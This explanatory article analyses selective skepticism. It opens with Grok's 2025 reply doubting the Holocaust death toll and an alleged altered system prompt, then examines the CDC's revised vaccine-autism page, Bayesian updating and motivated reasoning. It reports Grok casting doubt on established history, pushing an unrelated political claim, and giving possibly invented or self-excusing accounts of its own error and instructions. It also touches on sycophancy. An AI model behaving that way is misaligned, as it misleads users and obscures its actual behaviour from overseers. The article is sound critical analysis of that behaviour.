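# Selective skepticism in language models

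## What is selective skepticism?

Selective skepticism is the habit of demanding more evidence for some claims than for others when nothing about the claims or their sources justifies the difference. People do it often, usually without noticing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, can do it too. Because they write fluent, measured prose, their denial of something well established may look like caution.

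A reply posted in May 2025 by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on the social network X, shows most of the features of selective skepticism. Calcalist reported that a user had asked Grok how many Jews Hitler killed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reproduces the reply. Grok wrote that historical records, "often cited by mainstream sources," put the number at around six million, but that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence," since "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives." It added that the scale of the tragedy was "undeniable." The Independent's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot blames 'programming error' for Holocaust denial* (2025) pointed out that the US State Department counts gross minimization of the number of victims as a form of Holocaust denial.

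### The evidence for the figure

A large amount of primary evidence documents the Holocaust. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* lists surviving Nazi reports, population studies from before and after the war, records that Jews made at the time, and the papers of resistance groups. From these, historians count about 2.7 million Jews murdered at five killing centers, about 2 million in mass shootings at more than 1,500 places in eastern Europe, 800,000 to 1 million in ghettos and camps, and at least 250,000 elsewhere.

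A much cruder method gives a similar figure. According to The Holocaust History Project's *The Six Million Figure*, the earliest estimates compared the number of Jews in Europe before the war with the number left afterwards, allowing for those who had escaped. The *American Jewish Year Book* for 1947, as summarized by the Analytical Research and Sources Archive, put the world's Jewish population at about 16.6 million in 1939 and about 11 million in 1946.

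No single wartime document gives the total number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. According to *Documenting Numbers of Victims of the Holocaust and Nazi Persecution*, German officials began compiling statistics of the killing in 1942 and 1943, but the work broke down in the last year and a half of the war, and they destroyed many of the files once they saw they were losing. The exact total is therefore open to argument. The German historian Wolfgang Benz arrived at 6,269,027, History News Network notes, and other scholars have reached lower figures.

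A careful historian could have written any one of Grok's phrases. Historians ask for primary evidence, and they know that governments manipulate death tolls. One of the clearest examples comes from the Holocaust itself. The Soviet-era figure for deaths at Auschwitz was four million, which Franciszek Piper revised to about 1.1 million in 1991 after examining transport records. The overall total of six million did not change, because it had never depended on the Soviet figure. Piper doubted a specific number and knew which records to check, whereas Grok's response did not identify any record as missing or suspect.

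Grok's skepticism was selective because it did not treat other claims with the same doubt. In those same days, it was raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. In one such reply, it passed on reports of high murder rates from AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group, without warning that numbers can be manipulated, though it also reported that South African courts had rejected the genocide story. The Independent found that on the Sunday after its Holocaust answer, Grok again gave users the six million figure and described it as "widely corroborated by historians and institutions." The historical evidence had not changed since Thursday, so the difference was in how much proof Grok demanded.

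### How a language model comes by its answers

xAI's explanation makes sense only with some idea of how these systems work. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, adjusting its internal numbers over and over until the predictions improve. That collection holds the work of historians and the pamphlets of Holocaust deniers, and the model learns to continue both. In a further round of training, developers steer it toward the kind of answer they want. They show it sample conversations, have people or other models score its replies, and adjust the numbers so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. Much of a model's readiness to affirm, hedge or doubt comes from this later stage. Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date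 after which its training data contains little or nothing. It can learn of later events only from text that someone or something puts in front of it, such as search results.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary language, that a developer gives the model before the user's messages. Unlike a change made through training, a change to the system prompt takes effect at once. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a school for journalists, told Czopek that a single sentence in the prompt can fundamentally alter how such a system responds. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or while giving an answer.

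xAI put the blame on a system prompt. In the early hours of 14 May, the company said, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI restored the old version and promised to publish its prompts from then on, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). That statement dealt with the South African replies. Accounts differ on whether the company meant it to cover the Holocaust answer as well. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), the signatories wrote that xAI had blamed the Holocaust comment on the modification too. The Decoder reported on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected.

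Grok told users that a "programming error" and a rogue employee were responsible. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot cannot see who edits its instructions and can put together such an account from posts it has read. Futurism reported that Grok also told someone its answer had been "nuanced, not skeptical."

The connection is still plausible. Zeynep Tufekci, a researcher on AI and complex systems, got Grok to print what it presented as the altered prompt. It told Grok to accept "white genocide" as real, to highlight "the need for more primary data," and to remain "skeptical of mainstream narratives that dismiss these claims." Grok's Holocaust answer also uses the words "primary" and "mainstream." Grok may have garbled or invented the prompt text. If it is genuine, someone at xAI wrote selective skepticism into the instructions by telling Grok to accept one claim and ask for more data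 from anyone who rejected it. Grok would then have applied the same demand for data to the Holocaust, a subject the writer probably did not have in mind.

### Error, blanket skepticism and sycophancy

The definition depends on the evidential standard, which is the amount and quality of evidence someone requires before accepting a claim. This standard can reasonably vary. Probability theory shows precisely why a surprising claim needs more support than an ordinary one. The variation is a problem when neither the claim nor its source explains it.

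Selective skepticism differs from ordinary error. If Grok had answered "four million" because it mixed up the number with the Soviet figure for Auschwitz, it would have made a factual error. Instead, it gave the correct figure and expressed doubt about it. A reader can catch an error by checking one answer against a reference book, but needs at least two answers to establish selective skepticism, because a model that expresses one unreasonable doubt might doubt everything.

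Blanket skepticism means lowering trust in all evidence alike, whether sound or unsound. A model with this fault would ask for primary evidence behind every death toll in history. It would be tiresome and often wrong, but consistent. The museum that gives a death toll of six million for the Holocaust also gives one of around 3.3 million for Soviet prisoners of war. A blanket skeptic would doubt both numbers, so if a model doubts only the first, the difference needs explaining.

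Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user seems to want or believe. The question put to Grok was neutrally worded, so sycophancy does not obviously explain the doubt in its answer. (Musk did offer that kind of explanation two months later for a series of posts in which Grok praised Hitler, writing that it had been "too compliant to user prompts.") Sycophancy and selective skepticism can combine, for instance in a model that questions vaccine research only for users who distrust vaccines. A tester can distinguish them by removing the user's opinion from the question and checking whether the model still expresses doubt.

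### Denialism and its techniques

Denialism is the use of this kind of doubt to reject a well-supported conclusion, with arguments that look like legitimate criticism. *Denialism* (Diethelm and McKee, 2009) explained the idea to public-health researchers. It took its definition from the Hoofnagle brothers, a lawyer and a physiologist, who had described rhetorical arguments that give the appearance of legitimate debate where there is none. The paper lists five techniques, and John Cook, who studies climate misinformation, later popularized much the same list under the acronym FLICC: fake experts, logical fallacies, impossible expectations, cherry-picking and conspiracy theories.

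Impossible expectations matter most for language models because such expectations sound the most like rigor. In the early 1990s the tobacco company Philip Morris promoted a standard it called Good Epidemiological Practice, under which an odds ratio of 2 or less would not count as strong evidence that an exposure causes a disease. (An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of disease are twice as high among exposed people as among unexposed people.) The rule looked neutral because it applied to all of epidemiology, but it would have excluded a large body of research on many exposures. No epidemiological body would agree to it, yet British American Tobacco was still using the criterion years later to dismiss the risk from passive smoking. Applying a rule to everybody doesn't make it fair if its only justification is what it excludes.

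Cherry-picking can mean relying on the few papers that favor one's position. Opponents of vaccination relied for years on a *Lancet* paper about 12 children with autism, which only suggested a link with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and they continued to do so after 10 of its 13 authors had withdrawn the suggestion. Cherry-picking can also mean attacking the weakest papers on the accepted side as though the whole field depended on them. Another technique is to use fake experts to lend authority to claims that the evidence doesn't support. In 1974, an executive at the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds devised a system for scoring scientists by how far they supported the industry's position.

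Conspiracy theorists treat agreement among scientists as a reason to distrust them, and peer review as a way to suppress dissent. They may even accept theories that contradict each other. Schmid (2023), in *ESMH Summer School 2023*, cites research by Wood, Douglas and Sutton in which people who believed more strongly that Princess Diana was still alive also believed more strongly that she had been murdered. The other arguments rely on faulty logic. In an example from Diethelm and McKee, passive smoking is assumed to cause either a wide range of diseases or none, so doubt about whether it causes breast cancer is treated as doubt about whether it causes any of them.

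Each technique has a legitimate counterpart. Conspiracies do happen, as Diethelm and McKee grant, and weak papers deserve criticism. Spotting a technique is therefore a reason to look closer, but it does not settle whether the objection is fair. Diethelm and McKee advise exposing denialists' tactics instead of debating the substance, which is sensible where the consensus is as solid as it is on tobacco. On a question that researchers still dispute, the same advice would give people an excuse to ignore a fair objection. Diethelm and McKee also trace denialism to motives such as greed, ideology and eccentricity. Researchers can compare the standards a language model applies without settling whether it has motives.

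### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provides a human example of selective skepticism. Until November 2025, the federal public-health agency stated on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. The revised page, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim," on the grounds that research has "not ruled out" a causal role for the shots given to infants. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, said he had ordered the change himself, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. The revised wording was still in place in late July 2026.

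The department gives legal and scientific reasons for the revision. On the page, it cites the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. Spokesman Andrew Nixon called the revision a "common-sense update" in line with "gold standard science" and repeated that studies had not "definitively ruled out" an association.

No study could definitively rule out a link between vaccines and autism. A study that compares vaccinated with unvaccinated children produces an estimate and a margin of error. Suppose it finds autism equally common in both groups, give or take 10 percent. That result excludes a 30 percent rise but not a 5 percent rise. Halving the margin takes four times as many children, and no finite number brings it to zero. Even with a margin of 1 percent, a critic could still propose an effect of half a percent,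 or an effect in some small group that nobody had examined separately. The CDC page includes this last kind of objection, that the MMR studies fail to account for "potential vulnerable subgroups."

Studies can show that any remaining effect is too small to matter, which is what doctors ordinarily mean by "does not cause." Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, counts more than 40 high-quality studies in seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people. In *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*, the writer Mary Pezzulo (2026) jokes that, by the department's rule, nobody has evidence that she did not ride Godzilla to the supermarket during the Trojan War.

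The page contains a better argument than its headline. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, judged the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal relationship between the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine and autism. Later federal reviews left that finding unchanged. Someone who wrote only that researchers had studied this vaccine less directly than MMR would be expressing principled doubt, which follows from a rule the doubter would apply equally to the opposite claim.

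The department went well beyond that, and it changed its standard of evidence from one paragraph to the next. Its page treats federal reviewers as authorities when they call the evidence on infant vaccines insufficient. When the reviewers find, with high strength of evidence, no association between MMR and autism, the department objects that the studies were observational. Yet it says a correlation between rising autism rates and the growing number of childhood vaccines, which is also observational and far cruder, "does merit further study."

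The page is also inconsistent about Danish studies. It warns that a large Danish study clearing MMR may be unreliable for Americans, because Danish children follow a different vaccination schedule. It then cites another Danish study, of aluminum in vaccines, without mentioning the schedule. That study had found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, but the page cites a figure from its supplementary tables, a 67 percent higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminum in one group of children. Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., Demanded a Vaccine Study Be Retracted* reported that Kennedy had earlier demanded the retraction of a Danish study of vaccine aluminum in 1.2 million children, and that the journal refused.

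The page also mentions a study that found a threefold risk of autism after early hepatitis B vaccination, but adds that federal reviewers thought the evidence insufficient. The description fits a 2010 paper. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism*, a toxicology journal retracted that paper in May 2026, partly because it rested on only 31 cases of autism. The paper's two authors disagreed with the retraction and stand by their methods.

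Kennedy makes the opposite accusation. After another journal removed a paper on vaccines and sudden infant death, he asked in June 2026 whether "the same standards are applied consistently," as Becker's Behavioral Health's *RFK Jr. questions retraction of study linking autism and vaccines* reported. This is a fair question for any journal, but answering it requires comparing the retracted papers with papers of similar quality that reached the opposite conclusion, and the accusation alone doesn't provide that comparison.

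*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (Böhm, Schneider and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested the new wording in an online experiment with 2,989 American adults. One group read the CDC's earlier statement, another read the revised one, and a control group read neither. Those who read the revision judged vaccines riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. They also agreed more with typical denialist reasoning, such as conspiracy theories and the selective use of research. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reported that the effect was similar whatever the reader's politics.

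The experiment measured what people said they would do, which can differ from what they do at a clinic. The revised text also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of "not ruled out" from that of the accusation. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), the researchers do not see the result as a reason to avoid admitting uncertainty, but they ask officials to state it in proportion to the whole body of evidence.

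## When is it right to demand more evidence for one claim than for another?

People ask for more evidence for some claims than for others, usually with good reason. Most people would believe a neighbor who said she saw a fox in the garden, but they would ask for a photograph if she said she saw a tiger, even though her eyesight is equally good in both cases. Probability theory explains why the tiger claim needs more evidence, and also shows when demanding more evidence becomes unfair.

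### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99.

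Suppose two claims are each supported by a study with a likelihood ratio of 20. If the first claim began at even odds, it ends at 20 to 1, or about 95 percent. If the second began at 1 to 99, it ends at 20 to 99, or about 17 percent. Someone who accepts the first claim and still doubts the second has applied the same standard to both, because the difference comes from what they knew before seeing the studies.

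A selective skeptic would let the same study multiply the odds of one claim by 20 and the odds of the other by 2. If both claims began at even odds, one would end at 95 percent and the other at 67 percent, with nothing to explain the gap. The 67 percent would look like ordinary caution to someone who saw only that estimate.

In their review of decades of research on human bias, the psychologists Hahn and Harris (2014) defend Bayes' rule on grounds of accuracy. If forecasters are penalized by the square of their error, those whose numbers break the laws of probability receive a larger penalty than necessary. Other ways of updating beliefs also need larger samples, on average, to become as accurate as Bayes' rule.

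A stubborn doubter can defend almost any doubt by claiming a very low prior. But someone who remains at even odds after five independent studies, each favoring the claim with a likelihood ratio of 20, must have started at odds of 1 to 3.2 million. Few claims in medicine or history deserve such low odds, and the doubter should be able to point to the earlier evidence behind them. The doubter could fairly reply that the five studies share a flaw and so aren't independent, but only by saying what the flaw is.

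### When a surprising result counts against the study

Now suppose the quality of the study is uncertain. It has an 80 percent chance of being sound, in which case it reports the truth, and otherwise its result is a coin flip. If the claim is true, the study will favor it 90 percent of the time (80 percent because it is sound, and half of the remaining 20 percent by luck). If the claim is false, the study will favor it 10 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a favorable report is therefore 9.

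For a claim with a prior of 50 percent, a favorable report raises the probability to 90 percent. The chance that the study was sound stays at 80 percent.

Among 1,000 claims with a prior of 1 percent, each tested by one study, ten are true. Those ten produce nine favorable reports, eight from sound studies and one from an unsound study that is right by luck. The other 990 claims are false. Their sound studies all report against them, but about 198 of their studies are unsound, and half of those, 99, report in favor. Only 8 of the 108 favorable reports therefore come from sound studies. The likelihood ratio is still 9, but after a favorable report the study has about a 7 percent chance of being sound and the claim has about an 8 percent chance of being true.

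A reader who calls such a study "probably flawed" is right, even if they base that judgment only on its conclusion. The same reader could give a study with identical methods an 89 percent chance of being sound if it reported against the claim. Unequal ratings of study quality can therefore look like plain bias to an onlooker, but they are not enough to establish selective skepticism.

In *The influence of prior beliefs on scientific judgments of evidence quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler found that scientists judged research reports that agreed with their beliefs to be of higher quality than reports that disagreed. He offered a Bayesian analysis on which this could be defensible, though he also gave reasons against running science that way. The effect was stronger for general judgments, such as overall quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. A rational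 reader would show roughly the same pattern, because an improbable result is a reason to suspect that something went wrong but gives little indication of which step failed.

### Counting the prior twice

After concluding that the study has a 7 percent chance of being sound, the reader may make the mistake of reweighing its report as if the chance had been 7 percent from the start. The likelihood ratio then falls from 9 to about 1.2, and the claim's probability rises from 1 percent to 1.2 percent instead of 8. This counts the claim's improbability twice, once in the starting odds and again in the 7 percent. The 7 percent already reflects those odds because it comes from the same calculation as the 8 percent.

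Over several studies the difference becomes enormous. The table follows the same improbable claim through three independent studies that all favor it.

| Favorable studies | Correct updating | Double counting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| One | 8% | 1.2% |
| Two | 45% | 1.4% |
| Three | 88% | 1.7% |

Correct updating also means reassessing the earliest study. Once all three studies support the claim, the probability that the first was sound rises from 7 percent back to 78 percent. A reader who still dismisses it as flawed has failed to revise a provisional judgment.

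If reliability is a trait of the laboratory rather than of each study, one wildly improbable result is a legitimate reason to trust the laboratory less on other subjects, even when its results are welcome. Kucharski, in *Selective scepticism*, describes people who fail to do this when they notice the mistakes in a newspaper article on a subject they know, then turn the page and believe the next article. The novelist Michael Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

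### Is it rational to look harder at unwelcome evidence?

People also search harder for flaws in evidence that contradicts their beliefs. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, defends much of this behavior. He first rejects a cruder habit, which he calls Kripkean dogmatism after the philosopher Saul Kripke. The dogmatist reasons that because a certain belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading and can sensibly be ignored. Gilbert Harman pointed out that this reasoning fails because the new evidence may remove the justification for the belief, and therefore the justification for ignoring that evidence.

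In Kelly's example, Cebes is sure that humans have no immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. If Cebes rejects the argument because its conclusion is false, he is a dogmatist. But suppose his disbelief makes him study the argument closely, and he finds a real equivocation that he would otherwise have missed. His reason for rejecting the argument is now the equivocation, which would be an equally good reason for someone who believed in immortal souls. A pseudonymous neuroscience blogger similarly wrote in Discover Magazine that a creationist might find a real problem with some claim about evolution, but added that anyone who looks for problems on only one side ends up as a partisan for the other.

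On Kelly's account, how strongly a finding supports a claim depends on what other explanations a person is aware of. Suppose a finding has an 80 percent chance of turning up if a claim is true and apparently only a 4 percent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 20. Someone who dislikes the claim spends an afternoon looking for another explanation and thinks of a good one, which raises the 4 percent to 40 percent and lowers the ratio to 2. That work was honest, but if nobody looks as hard for other explanations of the studies that point the other way, their ratios stay at 20, and the result is selective skepticism.

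Kelly replies that how long to spend on a piece of evidence is a practical question, and the answer can depend on things like whether one has a plane to catch. He points out that scientists put more effort into explaining anomalies than into re-explaining what their theories already cover. He also argues that two people who read the same studies in a different order could end up with different beliefs without being irrational. Each has thought of explanations that the other hasn't, so they no longer have the same evidence in the broad sense.

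*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) interprets Kelly's view as committing him to calling selective scrutiny rational. But he adds the condition that people who know about this tendency should be less confident in the beliefs it favors. His defense therefore mostly excuses people who have never heard of the tendency. A company that builds a chatbot can't use that excuse, because its engineers can read about the tendency and test for it.

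#### Opposite conclusions from the same evidence

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) argues that two people can rationally change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. In its simplest example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so they reach opposite conclusions about who is the stronger player.

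The same idea can be applied to a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same conflicting studies and moved further apart. Suppose Alice thinks it 80 percent likely that the death penalty deters crime, and also 80 percent likely that most experts disagree with her. She assumes that a study has a 90 percent chance of giving the right answer when the experts are right, but that when they are wrong, their bias makes studies no better than coin flips. Alice then reads two studies, one on each side. The chance of such a split is 50 percent if the experts are wrong and 18 percent if they are right. She therefore takes the split as evidence that the experts are wrong, which probably means that she is right, and her confidence rises to about 88 percent. Bob starts with the reverse assumptions, and his confidence that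 the death penalty deters crime falls from 20 percent to about 12.

The effect depends on what Alice thinks of the experts. If she thought they were equally likely to lean either way, the two studies would cancel out and she would stay at 80 percent. Whether her reasoning is justified therefore depends on whether she has good grounds for distrusting the field. Someone convinced that all vaccine researchers are biased could do the same calculation with no errors in the arithmetic. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the people in the 1979 experiment reasoned like this, only that the results can't rule it out.

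They also ran their own online experiment with 417 people. Participants saw a chart of how common four invented diseases were, then two conflicting test results for one patient. In one version, a rational person should have discounted the less likely result and become more certain of the initial diagnosis. Among participants who first had to choose which test was right, 43 percent did become more certain, compared with 22 percent in a control group whose test results gave no reason to change their certainty. Among those who didn't have to choose first, the most common response was to become less certain. People tended toward the rational response, but many didn't follow the calculation. Because the diseases were invented, the experiment can't show how people treat evidence on subjects that matter to them.

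Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that people may reasonably judge a study by its conclusion. The "sin," in their view, was to then use that evidence to strengthen the belief they had judged it by. Jern and colleagues reply that a correct calculation sometimes does this, as it does with the medical tests. But the calculation still includes a small probability that the discounted result was right. People who ignore that result completely and count only the remaining evidence become overconfident.

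Such accounts cannot justify every pattern of belief. A gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green is irrational on any Bayesian account. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst applies a related limit, the martingale property, to political opinion. On the standard theory, people cannot expect evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction on average. For example, of 1,000 claims like the improbable one described earlier, 108 rise to a probability of about 8 percent and 892 fall to about 0.1 percent, but the average stays at exactly 1 percent. People's political views often do move predictably, so most rational accounts of polarization leave something out. Dorst still thinks it is a mistake to blame polarization mainly on irrationality.

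#### Trust in the source

Hahn and Harris base their defense on trust. A surprising report should lower a person's belief in what it contradicts, but it should also lower their trust in its source. Hahn and Harris therefore reject the "neutral evidence principle" that equally strong evidence for and against a claim should leave everyone's beliefs unchanged. When people with opposing views trust the sources differently, evidence that looks balanced to an experimenter may not be balanced for them.

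This argument needs more than a difference of opinion about the claim. In the coin-flip example, the likelihood ratios of one favorable and one unfavorable report multiply to 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the two reports together leave readers' beliefs unchanged, whatever their prior. For the reports to change their beliefs, readers need a separate reason to trust one source more than the other.

There is often a good reason to demand more evidence for one claim than for another. Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether a result in favor of a researcher's own theory carries the same weight as a result against it. Adapting the example gives one answer. Suppose unsound studies come out the way the researcher hopes nine times in ten, instead of half the time. A result in favor of the theory then has a likelihood ratio of about 5, while a result against it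 has a ratio of 41 to 1 in the other direction. It is right to treat the two results unequally because the difference comes from the researcher's stake, and the numbers would swap for a researcher who hoped for the opposite result.

Distrusting sources that disagree with you can still lead to the truth, at least in a simulation by the philosopher Erik Olsson that Hahn and Harris describe. Its agents learn from the world and from one another, and adjust their trust in others according to what those others report. Most of them converged on the truth, but the rest settled on a falsehood and distrusted everyone who disagreed. Hahn and Harris take this as a sign that the procedure can work well on average. A good average doesn't help the agents who settled on the falsehood, and it is even less reassuring for a chatbot, because one model can give the same wrong answer to millions of people. Begby,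 in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, similarly allows that individuals who make no error of reasoning can still form echo chambers that are bad for the group.

### The cost of being wrong

How much evidence a claim needs can depend on what would happen if it were wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid considering this. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. Declaring a drug free of a lethal ingredient takes more confidence than declaring a batch of belt buckles free of defects. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

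The threshold for a decision is easy to calculate. Suppose a company hears that its baby food may be contaminated. Recalling good food would cost $1 million, and leaving contaminated food on the shelves would do $19 million worth of harm. A recall is worthwhile whenever the probability of contamination is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5 percent. If the probability is 8 percent, the company should recall the food even though it is probably fine.

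It is less obvious whether people may also let the consequences of an error affect what they believe. Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to act on them. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who settles on a probability of 8 percent is also accepting a claim, that 8 percent is the right number, and has to decide when the evidence for it is sufficient.

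Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found the same problem in the data themselves. Pathologists who studied whether dioxin causes cancer had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumors. Counting doubtful slides as tumors raises more false alarms but misses fewer real cases. Their choice affects every probability later calculated from the slides.

Douglas is right that such choices are unavoidable, but they don't justify adjusting a probability to suit the stakes. The harm contamination would cause doesn't make it more likely. If the pathologists disclose how they classified doubtful slides, readers can allow for it, because the policy changes the likelihood ratio of a "tumor" reading in a known way. Readers can't make that correction if the pathologists raise their final estimate out of concern for public health without saying so. Douglas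 later made a similar distinction, arguing that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but are not reasons to think a claim true.

Stating a claim without qualification also has consequences, so a chatbot may reasonably check a drug dose more carefully than a film's release date, and suggest asking a pharmacist about the dose. But it should not present the dose as less certain than the evidence indicates.

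### Isolated demands for rigor

*Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gave a popular name to the practice of unfairly demanding more evidence for one claim than for another. Alexander imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who taught that everything is always changing, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow isn't the one the rancher bought. Yet he deposits the money from his thefts in a bank and expects the banker to treat him as the same person the next week.

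Alexander's other example is a "Science Czar" who reviews research on the minimum wage. When a study finds that the minimum wage helps the economy, the Czar asks for a stricter test of statistical significance. The researchers provide one, and he objects that their data only show a correlation. They run a randomized trial on whole countries, and he worries about unpublished studies that found nothing. Each of these objections is reasonable. Then someone reports a statistically insignificant trend in the other direction at six restaurants in Ohio, and the Czar says the question is settled. Kucharski describes ordinary people doing the same when they insist on randomized trials and then quote anecdotes for their own side.

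Alexander proposes asking whether people would apply their argument equally to everything else. He doesn't object to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's doubts about intelligence research, because Shalizi is just as strict about everything else.

It can be fair to demand more evidence for one claim than for another. A physicist might accept a report of a slightly better battery but insist that outside laboratories test a perpetual-motion machine, because centuries of failure make it very unlikely from the start that one works. Regulators require trials before a company sells a new drug, while a hospital may repaint its wards without one, because a bad drug can kill people. A journal may demand raw data only from an author who once fabricated results. A historian may want documents for a battle that supposedly killed 50,000 people in 1850, but not for a quarrel between two farmers. Such a battle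 would have left records, so their absence is strong evidence against it, but a real quarrel would probably have left none.

These demands are fair because each follows from a rule that applies equally to both sides. The physicist would demand the same evidence for a friend's perpetual-motion machine. The Czar has no such rule for rejecting a randomized trial while accepting evidence from six restaurants. An isolated demand is therefore a reason to ask for the rule behind it. That rule also needs justification, since people can invent a rule to fit the conclusion they want, as Philip Morris did with its threshold for epidemiology.

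Kucharski warns against people whose standard for good evidence "varies inversely with how strongly they already believe something." The warning applies to the kind of evidence they accept, but they should still require more evidence for claims they find less likely. A physicist needs far more evidence for perpetual motion than for a claim about a battery, but should accept a careful measurement as evidence in both cases.

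### Conditions for principled doubt

Doubting one claim more than another is principled if it meets all of the following conditions.

1. The doubter can name a relevant difference between the claims, such as their priors, their sources, the traces they should have left or the cost of a mistake, and can support it with earlier evidence. Grok named no such difference when it doubted the Holocaust death toll.
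2. The doubter would raise the same objection against a study on the other side with similar methods and a comparable source. The CDC's revised page fails here in its treatment of observational studies.
3. The prior enters the calculation only once. Readers may conclude that a surprising study is probably unsound, but they may not then reduce the weight of its result for the same reason.
4. The doubter can say in advance what evidence would be enough, and someone could in principle obtain it. A demand that researchers "definitively" rule out any effect of a vaccine doesn't qualify.
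5. The doubt can be reversed. If later studies support the claim, the doubter restores credit to the earlier ones, and a doubter who distrusts a source also distrusts it when its reports are welcome.
6. A high cost of error may change what the doubter does, or how much checking the doubter does first, but it leaves the stated probability alone.

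## What is motivated reasoning in people, and do models reproduce it?

When people's doubts don't meet the conditions for principled doubt, the usual explanation is that they want a particular answer. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning steered toward a conclusion by something other than the evidence for it. Researchers have borrowed many of their tests of language models from experiments on people. Psychologists still disagree about how many of those experiments show that people were influenced by what they wanted, rather than only by what they already believed.

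### Kunda's account

The standard account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) separated accuracy goals from directional goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer, as a smoker might when reading about lung cancer.

Accuracy goals often make people think harder. In a simulated murder trial run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify their verdict were less swayed by the evidence they saw first. People who learned this only after seeing the evidence were swayed as much as those who never had to justify a verdict, which suggests that the goal changes how people take information in. Accuracy goals can also make judgments worse. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight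 to irrelevant details.

Kunda argues that people with directional goals try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and draw the conclusion they want only if they can build one. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers more of her successes than her failures. She feels objective because each memory is real, and she doesn't notice that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted a different conclusion. If she doesn't find enough support, she accepts the unwelcome conclusion.

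Thomas Gilovich wrote in 1991 that people ask "Can I believe this?" when they like a claim and "Must I believe this?" when they dislike it. The answer to the first question is usually yes, because almost any claim has some evidence in its favor, and the answer to the second is usually no, because almost any body of evidence has some flaw. Someone could therefore answer both questions honestly and still end up believing mostly what they liked.

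Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) showed in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* that the second question can improve reasoning. A questionnaire classed 44 Cornell students as high or low in "emotional lability," roughly how strong and changeable their emotions were. Each student then heard a hypothesis that everyone in one of these classes dies early. Four cards stood for four people, with lability on one side and early or late death on the other, and the visible sides read "low," "high," "early death" and "late death." The students had to pick the two cards that could prove the hypothesis wrong. If the hypothesis is that high lability means early death, these are the "high" card, which might have a late death on its back, and the "late death" card, which might have high lability on its back. Most people overlook the "late death" card.

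Of the 24 students whose own class was supposed to die early, 11 chose correctly, compared with only 2 of the other 20. The threatened students were right to look for a counterexample, and the others should have looked for one too.

### The classic experiments

The best-known experiment on motivated reasoning is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states changed their laws, and the other compared neighboring states. They varied which method went with which result, so a general preference for one method could not explain how students rated the studies.

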